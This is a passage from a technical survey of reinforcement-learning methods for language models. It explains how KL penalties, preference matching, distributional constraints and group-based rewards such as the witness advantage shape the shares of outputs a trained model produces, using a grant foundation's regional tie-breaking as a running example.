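The second reply suggests a practical solution. The foundation could make a random draw itself, put the result in the prompt, and tell the model to follow it if the applicants are tied. A judge who sees only that case can then check whether the model followed the draw. Because the randomness comes from outside the model, the model only has to learn a deterministic rule. If the foundation uses the shuffled slips for its draws, it also meets its quota.

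### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without an outside draw, the policy has to supply the randomness itself. As Zahavy and colleagues' entropy example showed, no fixed reward makes an even split the only best policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains that the KL penalty singles out one best policy where several would otherwise tie. For a single prompt, the objective is

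$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

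$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and it assigns some probability to every response the reference model might give.

The formula also works in reverse. To make a target distribution $q$ optimal, set

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

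This works for any target that gives a positive share to every response the reference model can produce and none to any other response. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to recover a target distribution exactly. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

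Suppose a reference model that should pick random digits answers 7 in 37% of cases and each other digit in 7%. To give each digit a probability of 10%, the reward for a 7 has to be lower than the others by $\beta\ln(0.37/0.07)$, or $1.67\beta$. This difference corrects for the reference model's bias toward 7. No judge comparing a 7 with a 3 would see a reason for it, since a 7 is not a worse digit.

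The correction is also fragile. If a developer keeps the same rewards but halves $\beta$, the share of 7s falls to 2%. It also falls to 2% if the developer keeps both the rewards and $\beta$ but starts from a model that already picks digits evenly.

### Equal rewards keep the old shares

A judge who is indifferent between the digits gives them all the same reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) write the optimum as a ratio, in which $Z$ cancels:

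$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, however large or small $\beta$ is. The digit model would still answer 7 in 37% of cases.

Training can do worse than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of one. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving only one answer, in most cases 1, which was already more likely under the reference model. The runs that ended with only 2s can't have reached the optimum, because with equal rewards the optimum never favours the answer that is less likely under the reference model. Presumably chance differences between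 early samples built up during training.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, applies the reverse formula to responses that score above a threshold. It picks the good response that the reference model finds likeliest, $z$, and gives every good response $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The optimum then gives all good responses the same probability. In many runs on the integer task, the model learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often. In a test on open-ended questions, the number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the form of the penalty. MARA showed no improvement over GRPO on a measure based on the meaning of the answers.

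With MARA, a judge only has to decide whether each response is good enough, and the training program looks up the reference probabilities. But MARA's target is an even split, so a foundation that wanted to give one region 30% of the wins would have to build that number into the reward.

### How votes become shares

Rewards learned from comparisons also encode the proportions in which raters disagree. In the late applications example, when 60% of raters favored a decision, the policy made that decision 60% of the time at a penalty weight of 1 and 98% of the time at a weight of 0.1. This is because a 60–40 split means odds of 1.5 among the raters, and the best policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The table shows how often the best policy chooses draft A over draft B for three rater splits. The last column is for a reference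 model that chooses A only 20% of the time.

| Raters preferring A | Even reference, $\beta=1$ | Even reference, $\beta=0.1$ | Even reference, $\beta=0.01$ | 20% reference, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 21% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | about 100% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | about 100% | 50% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. At those settings, the preference of a large minority almost disappears from the output. Slocum and colleagues point out that this also affects choices nobody cares much about. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model may use it nearly every time.

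In the last column, $\beta$ is 1, but the policy still doesn't match the raters because it inherits the reference model's bias toward B. Matching the raters requires both the right penalty weight and a reference model that gives the options equal probability.

### Setting a share of biographies

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set the target share directly in an early experiment, reported in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They used a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had been further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the target was half.

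They distinguished pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy, from distributional constraints, which apply to the outputs as a set. "Every text is about sport" is pointwise, and "half the texts mention a woman" is distributional. Among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, they looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a$. For a distributional constraint on a feature $\phi(x)$, which is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, the solution is

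$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}.$$

The bonus $\lambda$ is measured in log-odds. Raising the share of biographies that are of women from 7% to 50% takes a bonus of $\ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59$. The formula multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that rewards for individual outputs can't enforce distributional constraints. That is true of reward alone, but their target is also the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training with a reward of $\beta\lambda$ for each biography of a woman. A judge could give that reward one text at a time. Only setting its size requires knowledge of the whole set, and the right size depends on the model. A reward of 2.59 would take a model that starts at 20% to 77%, which is past the target.

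To find $\lambda$, they sampled biographies from the original model and adjusted the extra weight on those about women until their weighted share matched the target. They then trained a new model to imitate the reweighted distribution. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of half.

Another run had four targets at once. Business and sport, which had to fall to 10% each, ended at 10.2% and 11.9%. Science and art, which had to rise to 40% each, reached only about 20% and 32%, although science had started at 1.5%. In the hardest test, all the biographies had to be about scientists and half had to be about women. The trained model wrote about scientists 75% of the time and women 29% of the time.

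The formula itself meets the targets, so the shortfall came from training. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) closed most of the gap on the hardest test without more training. Its method compares each text's weight under the target with its probability under the trained model, and is more likely to discard texts that the model produces too often. When it kept one text in ten, 44.8% of the kept texts were about women and 99.7% were about scientists. Keeping one in 1,000 brought the shares very close to their targets, at 49.5% and 99.8%, but required 1,000 drafts for each biography kept.

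Both projects used simple automatic labels. A biography counted as about a woman or a man based on its pronouns, so the results show control over gender as measured by pronouns, not over how fairly the texts described people.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Later work tried to make the policy's shares match the raters' preferences without anyone setting the shares by hand. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the virtual disappearance of minority preferences during RLHF "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

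They trace the problem to the reference model. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, it often gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be one reason. If every token has a probability of one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The KL penalty carries such differences into the trained policy, even though they have nothing to do with what raters want.

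Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the best policy match the reward model exactly:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

With two responses, this gives each the share that Bradley–Terry predicts raters would choose. Let $R(\pi)$ be the term added to each response's reward. At the optimum, a small shift of probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has to be the same for every response. Matching also means that $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Combining the two gives

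$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log\pi + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect which policy is best. $C_1$ adds the same amount for every policy, and so does $C_2/\pi$, because multiplying it by $\pi$ and summing over $k$ responses always gives $kC_2$. The remaining term, $-\log\pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, so the method, preference-matching RLHF, maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that assigns every possible response the same probability.

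Such a reference model does not distinguish sentences from gibberish, and there is far more gibberish. Suppose one sensible response has a reward of 10 and a million meaningless ones have a reward of zero. The sensible response gets only about 2% of the probability, because its weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while the meaningless ones have a combined weight of a million. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem with a small model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is from one token to the next, was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with standard RLHF.

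To solve this, they applied the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They then measured how far each trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the new method. On OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68.

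These are clear improvements, but the models remained far from a perfect match, which would score zero. The Llama responses also more than doubled in length, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so their output did not become more varied as the match improved. The match was measured against the reward model's preferences, so it doesn't show whether either model represented people better.

Matching applies to whole texts, but people usually care about what the texts recommend. Suppose raters are evenly split between tea and coffee, and the model knows ten equally good ways to suggest tea but only one way to suggest coffee. All 11 responses have the same reward, so under exact matching the model recommends tea 91% of the time. To give each drink half, someone has to group the responses by drink, much as Khalifa and colleagues used a label to identify biographies of women.

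### Later methods

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts. One, with weight $\alpha$, rewards entropy. The other, with weight $\beta$, penalises responses that the reference model finds unlikely. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to the alternative, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

Ordinary RLHF sets $\alpha=\beta$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and keeping $\beta$ small makes the policy choose each response about as often as raters prefer it. In the example where 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model chooses it 20% of the time, the policy chooses A 57% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. With the ordinary penalty, it chooses A 27% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 94% at $\beta=0.1$.

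In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method made text more varied with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make output more random. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full matching.

Dymetman gives a reason a low penalty weight can be harmful even when the formula's optimum is well spread out. A real model may be unable to represent that optimum, so training selects among imperfect policies. In a small example, three of five possible responses are correct. One available policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct responses. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives one response 88% of the probability. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its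 five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for concentration.

A developer who lowers $\beta$ to get more correct answers may therefore lose the balance among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to expected reward itself and proposes correcting the reward instead of relying on the penalty. Other methods compare samples from the policy with the target during training.

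### Whether raters' votes are the right target

Matching the raters makes sense only if their disagreement is worth reproducing. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a factual question, a model that matches them gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit their goal to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. A policy that favours the majority removes some of that error, as a vote would.

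Even for matters of taste, proportional allocation can serve people badly. Suppose 60% of users want tea and 40% want coffee, and the model can't tell which users want which. If it recommends tea at random 60% of the time and coffee otherwise, it satisfies $0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4 = 52\%$ of users. If it always recommends tea, it satisfies 60%, and if it asks each user first, it can satisfy everyone.

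The argument for matching is stronger when a model influences public debate. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time could reinforce that view across millions of conversations. But the model would then need to match the public's views, and raters may not be representative of the public. About 40 contractors provided the preference data for InstructGPT. Even in a random sample of 40 people, a 60% majority would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

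The grant foundation wants each region's share of the money to follow its number of eligible applicants, which it can find by counting them. Readers' votes don't measure this. If 60% of readers prefer the northern application in a particular pair, that is evidence about which application is better, and perhaps a reason to fund it outright, but it doesn't imply that the North should get 60% of the money.

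Sometimes a lottery is unnecessary because one response can contain the whole distribution. An answer to a question about income inequality could describe all four policies and list how many people support each. A judge with the survey results could check that answer without seeing any others.

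## Rewards that depend on what the policy currently does

A fixed reward can produce a chosen split between regions only if whoever sets it knows how often the reference model picks each one. The alternative is to measure how often the policy picks each region during training and keep adjusting the reward accordingly. If the model has been picking the northern applicant in 70% of ties and the target is 50%, picking the southern applicant should get a higher reward. Once the shares are equal, both picks should get the same reward. If the foundation can write its objective for the whole policy as a formula, the formula's slope gives the size of these rewards.

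### The slope as a reward

Let $F$ be the objective and let $d(x,y)$ be how often the policy meets prompt $x$ and gives response $y$. A small change in the policy changes $F$ by approximately

$$\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial F}{\partial d(x,y)} \times \big(\text{change in } d(x,y)\big).$$

This has the form of a decomposable objective in which each response has the score $\partial F/\partial d(x,y)$, so any smooth objective behaves like an average of scores for single responses close to the current policy. The developer can train on those scores for a while, measure the policy again, recompute the scores and repeat.

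For the ties, let $n$ and $s$ be the northern and southern shares, and let $F = -(n-0.5)^2-(s-0.5)^2$. The score for a northern pick is $-2(n-0.5)$. At a 70–30 split, a northern pick scores −0.4 and a southern one +0.4. At 60–40, the scores are −0.2 and +0.2, and at an even split both are zero.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) call such a score a pseudo-reward in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the pseudo-reward as its reward would follow the direction that most improves the whole-policy objective. The pseudo-reward depends on the policy's current frequencies, so their algorithm re-estimates it in every round.

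The approximation holds only for small changes. At a 70–30 split, the policy that scores highest always picks the South, which puts it further from the target than the policy it replaces.

### A game between rewards and policies

Zahavy and colleagues have an algorithm that works even if the policy overshoots in every round. It applies to convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. The height of such a graph at any point equals the height of its highest tangent there. Each tangent is linear, so each one corresponds to a fixed reward. In symbols,

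$$\min_{d} f(d) = \min_{d}\max_{\lambda}\big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a list of costs, one for each prompt and response, and $f^*(\lambda)$ is the constant that makes the tangent touch the graph.

This turns the problem into a game between two algorithms. The cost player chooses $\lambda$, and the policy player uses ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $-\lambda$ to look for a policy with a low cost. In the simplest version, the cost player sets $\lambda$ to the slope of $f$ at the average of all the policies so far. The policy player then finds the best policy for that reward, which changes the average.

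Suppose the North should win 30% of ties, so $f(n)=(n-0.3)^2$, and the first policy always picks the North. When the average northern share is above 30%, the slope is positive and the reward favours the South. Below 30%, the reward favours the North.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region the policy always picks | N | S | S | S | N | S | S | N | S | S |
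| Average northern share so far | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 38% | 33% | 30% |

The policies in the table are each far from the target, but their average reaches it. To use the result, the foundation would pick one of the ten policies at random for each tie. Picking one policy for the whole year would give the same expected share, but one region would win every tie. Mutti and colleagues found this gap between long-run and finite-batch results for curved objectives.

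The average converges because neither player does much worse than it could have done with hindsight. A player's regret is how much better, per round, it would have done with the best single choice for all the rounds. Let $\bar d$ be the average policy and $d^*$ the best possible one. The value $f(\bar d)$ is the highest cost that any tangent assigns to the average policy. If the cost player has low regret, the costs it charged come close to this value. If the policy player has low regret, it paid little more than $d^*$ would have paid. And $d^*$ never pays more than $f(d^*)$, because every tangent lies on or below the graph. Together, these give

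$$f(\bar d) \le f(d^*) + \text{the two players' regrets}.$$

With standard algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

The policy player doesn't have to finish training in every round. Zahavy and colleagues prove that one known algorithm can make a single update per round, and they conjecture that others can too. Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to large environments described by a limited number of known features. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, if the learner reuses data from earlier rounds, and about 16 times as much if it collects fresh data for each round. Neither proof covers language models.

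Several older methods are versions of this game. One is the use of multipliers for group fairness, where the costs are penalties for violating each constraint. Another is apprenticeship learning, in which an agent imitates an expert. With a squared-distance objective, the agent's reward for an action is how often the expert takes it minus how often the agent does.

A frozen reward model can't be the cost player, because it gives a northern pick the same score whether the policy makes that pick in 10% of ties or 90%, and the cost player has to respond to that difference. Retraining the reward model on new judgments doesn't help if the judges still see one case at a time. Freezing the rewards that the game ends with wouldn't help either. In the example, the slope at 30% is zero, and under a reward of zero every policy scores the same. A frozen model can still supply labels, such as which region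 won, and a program can count the labels and compute the slope.

The same method can teach the foundation's rule for late applications, "admit all or reject all, but always the same". If the policy admits a share $a$ of them at random and rejects a share $b$, two late applicants get the same decision with probability $a^2+b^2$. When it admits 60%, the slope of this probability is 1.2 for admitting and 0.8 for rejecting, so the more common decision gets the higher reward. Small repeated updates therefore lead the policy to admit all late applicants if the starting share is above 50%, or reject them all if it is below. No fixed reward can leave the choice of rule open in this way. The argument for averaging doesn't apply here because the objective has two separate optima, and an average of "always admit" and "always reject" would bring the inconsistency back. The developer has to keep the last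 policy instead.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Such rewards are worth trying on language models, which are bad at producing outcomes in requested proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they asked for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, all 200 answers were A.

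Error here is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Over five such tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time, and 0.03 for two prompts that asked the model to describe the distribution. The task stated the distribution, so the model could describe it largely by repeating it. But the gap also appeared on 100 opinion-poll questions where the model had to estimate the public's answers. The error was 0.22 when the model was asked for the whole distribution and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as each of 100 simulated people.

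Raising the sampling temperature can't correct this. On some tasks, the model favoured its first choice so strongly that a 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

The problem grows during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, had an error of 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training can't be the only cause, since supervised fine-tuning produced one of the largest changes, and a Mistral model with no RLHF stage also got worse. Jang and colleagues point out that when each answer is rewarded separately, the optimal policy is to repeat the best one. They suggest rewarding groups of samples instead, but didn't test this.

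### Rewarding each response against its group

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did. Each of their prompts describes a target distribution $q$ over a finite list of outcomes and asks for one draw. GRPO already generates a group of $G$ responses to every prompt, so the group can serve as a measurement of the policy. If response $i$ gives the outcome $x_i$, its reward is

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

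where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other $G-1$ responses with the same outcome. An outcome that is too rare among the others earns a positive reward, and one that is too common earns a negative reward. This is the slope of the squared distance $\sum_x (\pi(x)-q(x))^2$, with its sign reversed and with the group's frequencies in place of the policy's true probabilities. Arabi and colleagues call it the witness advantage.

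The paper's worked example has six responses. With its letters replaced by regions, the target is 50% North, 30% South and 20% West, and the responses are three Norths, one South, one West and one that names no valid region. For each North, two of the other five responses are also North, so the reward is $2(0.5-0.4)=0.2$. No other response is South, so the South response gets $2(0.3-0)=0.6$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.27, from each reward.

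| Response | Target | Share of the other five | Reward | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (three responses) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| South | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| West | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.13 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The update makes South and West more likely, North slightly less likely and invalid answers much less likely. An update from one group of six is noisy, but Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the mean is subtracted, the average update over many groups points exactly in the direction that reduces the squared distance fastest.

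This holds only if the count for each response excludes that response. Including it would add the same amount for every outcome, so the addition itself wouldn't favour any of them. But the program would then divide the other matches by $G$ instead of $G-1$, which would weaken the penalty on common outcomes and let the policy concentrate on them.

### Why simpler scores fail

Scoring the whole group by its distance from the target and giving every response that score provides no training signal under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which leaves zero for every response when the rewards are all the same.

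Arabi and colleagues tried to make the idea work by splitting 256 responses to one prompt into four subgroups of 64, scoring each subgroup and comparing the four scores. This gives a signal, but the score is biased because even a perfect policy rarely matches its target in 64 draws. If the target is an even split between two regions, 64 fair draws miss it by five percentage points on average.

The bias can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one large region should win 90% of the time and 64 small districts should share the other 10%. A policy that always picks the large region has a distance of exactly 0.1. A policy that follows the target has an average distance of 0.106 in groups of 64, because most of the districts win nothing and a few win more than their share. The subgroup score therefore ranks the policy that excludes the small districts above the one that follows the target.

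Whether this counts as an error depends on the goal. The subgroup score measures the right thing if the goal concerns the finite batch itself, but a foundation that wants every district to have a fair chance would consider this an error.

Another simplification keeps a separate reward for each response but uses only its sign, +1 for outcomes that are too rare and −1 for those that are too common. This works for common outcomes but fails for rare ones. Take an outcome with a target of 0.1% and a group of 64. Its share of the other 63 responses is either zero, which is too low, or at least 1/63, about 1.6%, which is too high. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appears among them, and the average reward stays positive until the policy produces the outcome about 1.1% of the time, 11 times the target. The full reward avoids this because its size also varies. It is +0.002 when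 the outcome is absent from the other responses and −0.03 when it appears once, so the many small rewards and few large penalties cancel on average when the policy produces the outcome at the target rate.

For the same reason, Arabi and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

### Results on new distributions and on opinions

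Arabi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for about an hour on one GPU. The training set had 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as biased coins and Poisson counts. The test below uses 100 targets from five other families. The error is the median total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show in the same number of draws. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

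| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Asking for a list of probabilities, then sampling from it | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The second row qualifies Jang and colleagues' finding that models can describe distributions they can't sample from. The small model usually named the right family and parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its samples. Here it had to calculate the probabilities from a formula or a description, while GPT-4o had mostly repeated numbers from the prompt.

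Supervised training did better than the witness advantage on families it had seen, with an error of 0.05 against 0.10 on the training targets. It also lowered scores by ten points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. The paper acknowledges that part of this loss comes from the training setup, since the supervised run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Earlier researchers who used a lighter form of supervised training reported little damage.

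The improvement on new families was uneven. The error fell from 0.61 to 0.14 for one family and didn't fall for another. A model trained on a single target reached a pooled error of 0.397, almost as low as the main run's, even though its output depended little on the parameter in the prompt and it got worse on two of the five families. The pooled figure therefore overstates how well a model follows stated shares in general.

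In the comparison of rewards, the experimental results for the sign alone closely matched the theory. On training targets with many rare outcomes, the total variation distance ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full reward, while on the other targets the two did about equally well. The evidence against subgroup scores is weaker. They did not improve results overall on the training targets without many rare outcomes, but on the new families they removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on the group size. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39%, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped at every size.

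A separate run used tasks closer to a survey. The training prompts listed either the colours of balls in an urn or a national population's answers to an opinion question, with the probability of each. The table gives the same error measure, averaged over three runs for the trained model.

| Test | Untrained 1.5B model | Untrained Llama 8B | Trained 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
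| Opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences by demographic group (not in training) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

These gains are much larger than those on the unfamiliar distributions, perhaps because each question had at most six options. In the last row, the model had to work out the shares from the context, so the training improved more than its ability to copy numbers. MMLU fell slightly, by 2.1 points.

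### One reward for a set of responses

Some goals for a set of responses have no target distribution. A developer may want a model's attempts at a hard problem to include different methods without caring which methods appear or how often. Set reinforcement learning handles such goals by giving one score to a set of responses to the same prompt. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of correct answers in the set by the variety of methods, which is the number of distinct methods divided by the size of the set. A language model sorts the responses by method.

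The average set score always equals the average reward over single responses, if each response's reward is the expected score of the sets that contain it. Orney and colleagues stress that this reward depends on what else the policy tends to produce, so the problem is still not ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward is the slope of the set objective, up to a constant factor.

To estimate it, they generate a pool of responses, form many overlapping sets from the pool, score every set and subtract the average set score from each. Each response receives the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. Suppose three of four responses are correct and use the same method, and the fourth is wrong but uses a new one. The set of three correct responses scores $1\times\frac13=0.33$. Each of the three sets that include the wrong response scores $\frac23\times\frac23=0.44$. The average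 is 0.417, so the wrong response receives +0.028 and each correct one receives −0.009.

Rewarding a wrong answer above correct ones is deliberate, because a new method may succeed later even if its first attempts fail. This would be a poor rule for grant decisions, where each answer counts by itself. In mathematics, the rule preserved variety that ordinary training lost. On several test sets, it raised the share of problems that a four-billion-parameter model solved at least once in a given number of attempts by up to 20% over GRPO. Once each had 32 attempts, the GRPO model solved fewer problems than even the model it started from.

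Each response in *Poly-EPO* ends up with its own reward because it belongs to a different collection of sets, even though Orney and colleagues insist that all members of a set share one signal. In practice, the method is therefore closer than it sounds to that of Arabi and colleagues, who argue that each response needs its own signal. The separate rewards also explain why *Poly-EPO* keeps a training signal that is lost when GRPO gives the whole group a single score.

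*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the variety score with a test of usefulness. The model reads a set of its own attempts and writes a final answer, and the set's reward is how often that answer is correct. With more attempts and more rounds of combining them, performance was up to 15% higher than with GRPO.

### Curved objectives and small groups

All these methods estimate a policy's frequencies from a few samples, and a curved objective turns sampling noise into bias. Subtracting the group mean gives the witness advantage a small bias of this kind, but the effect is drastic for a group of two. If the two responses differ, neither has a match, so only their target probabilities matter and training always favours the outcome that is likelier under the target. Arabi and colleagues derive the distribution that training approaches for larger groups. The table applies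 their formula to a target of 70% North and 30% South.

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern share that training approaches | 100% | 90% | 80% | 73.3% | 70.3% |

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) replaces the average success rate over prompts with the average of $f(p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on one prompt and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as the logarithm. The slope $f'(p)$ becomes the weight on each prompt. For the logarithm, this weight is $1/p$, so a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time has a weight of 10, and one it solves 90% of the time has a weight of about 1.1.

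The policy's true success rate is unknown, and a small group of responses may contain no successes. With $p=0.1$ and eight responses, this happens 43% of the time, and there is then no correct answer to reinforce, whatever the weight. If the program divides by the observed success rate whenever it is above zero, the average weight on a correct response in a group of $n$ is $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$ instead of $1/p$.

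| Success rate | 1 response | 8 responses | 64 responses | Intended weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 7.7 | 47 | 100 |

With one response per prompt, every weight is 1, so the curved objective reduces to the ordinary average. Larger groups of responses recover the intended objective, but hard prompts need much larger groups than easy ones.

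Xiong and colleagues therefore spend more samples on hard prompts. One version keeps generating until it has enough correct answers. Another estimates each prompt's success rate from earlier passes through the data, starting from a prior guess so the estimate never reaches zero. With the same total number of samples, training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO.

### When the property spans many prompts

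Computing the witness advantage requires a target, which the task supplied in Arabi and colleagues' experiments. A foundation that can recognise a fair record but can't write down its objective would have to learn that objective from people's judgments before it could compute a slope.

The outcomes must also form a finite list that a program can count. This works for "North" and "South", but two essays are almost never identical, so every essay would arbitrarily look too rare or too common. Arabi and colleagues propose measuring similarity between texts instead of counting exact matches, but leave that to future work. Until then, someone has to sort free text into categories first, as Khalifa and colleagues did with biographies.

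A harder problem for the foundation is that *Sample What You Say*, *Poly-EPO*, *SPIRAL* and *Reinforce-Ada* all draw each group from a single prompt. That suits random digits and simulated survey answers, where the policy should vary on every prompt, but regional balance only has to hold across prompts. A policy that picks the North 90% of the time in one tie and 10% in the next has the right overall share, yet the witness advantage would push it towards 50% in both.

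To train the overall share, a developer could count picks across a batch of different ties and use the slope at that share as the reward. With 256 independent ties, the estimated share would have a standard error of about three percentage points. At a northern share of 70%, every northern pick would earn −0.4 and every southern pick +0.4. GRPO's subtraction would preserve this difference as long as the drafts for a tie included both regions. If the policy always picked the same region in a tie, all its drafts would earn the same reward, so training would not change that pick, however lopsided the overall share became.

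The foundation could add this reward to a reward for merit. The regional term would then reverse the decisions where the two applicants were closest in merit, but not those where one applicant was clearly better.

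## Judging sets of outputs and whole policies

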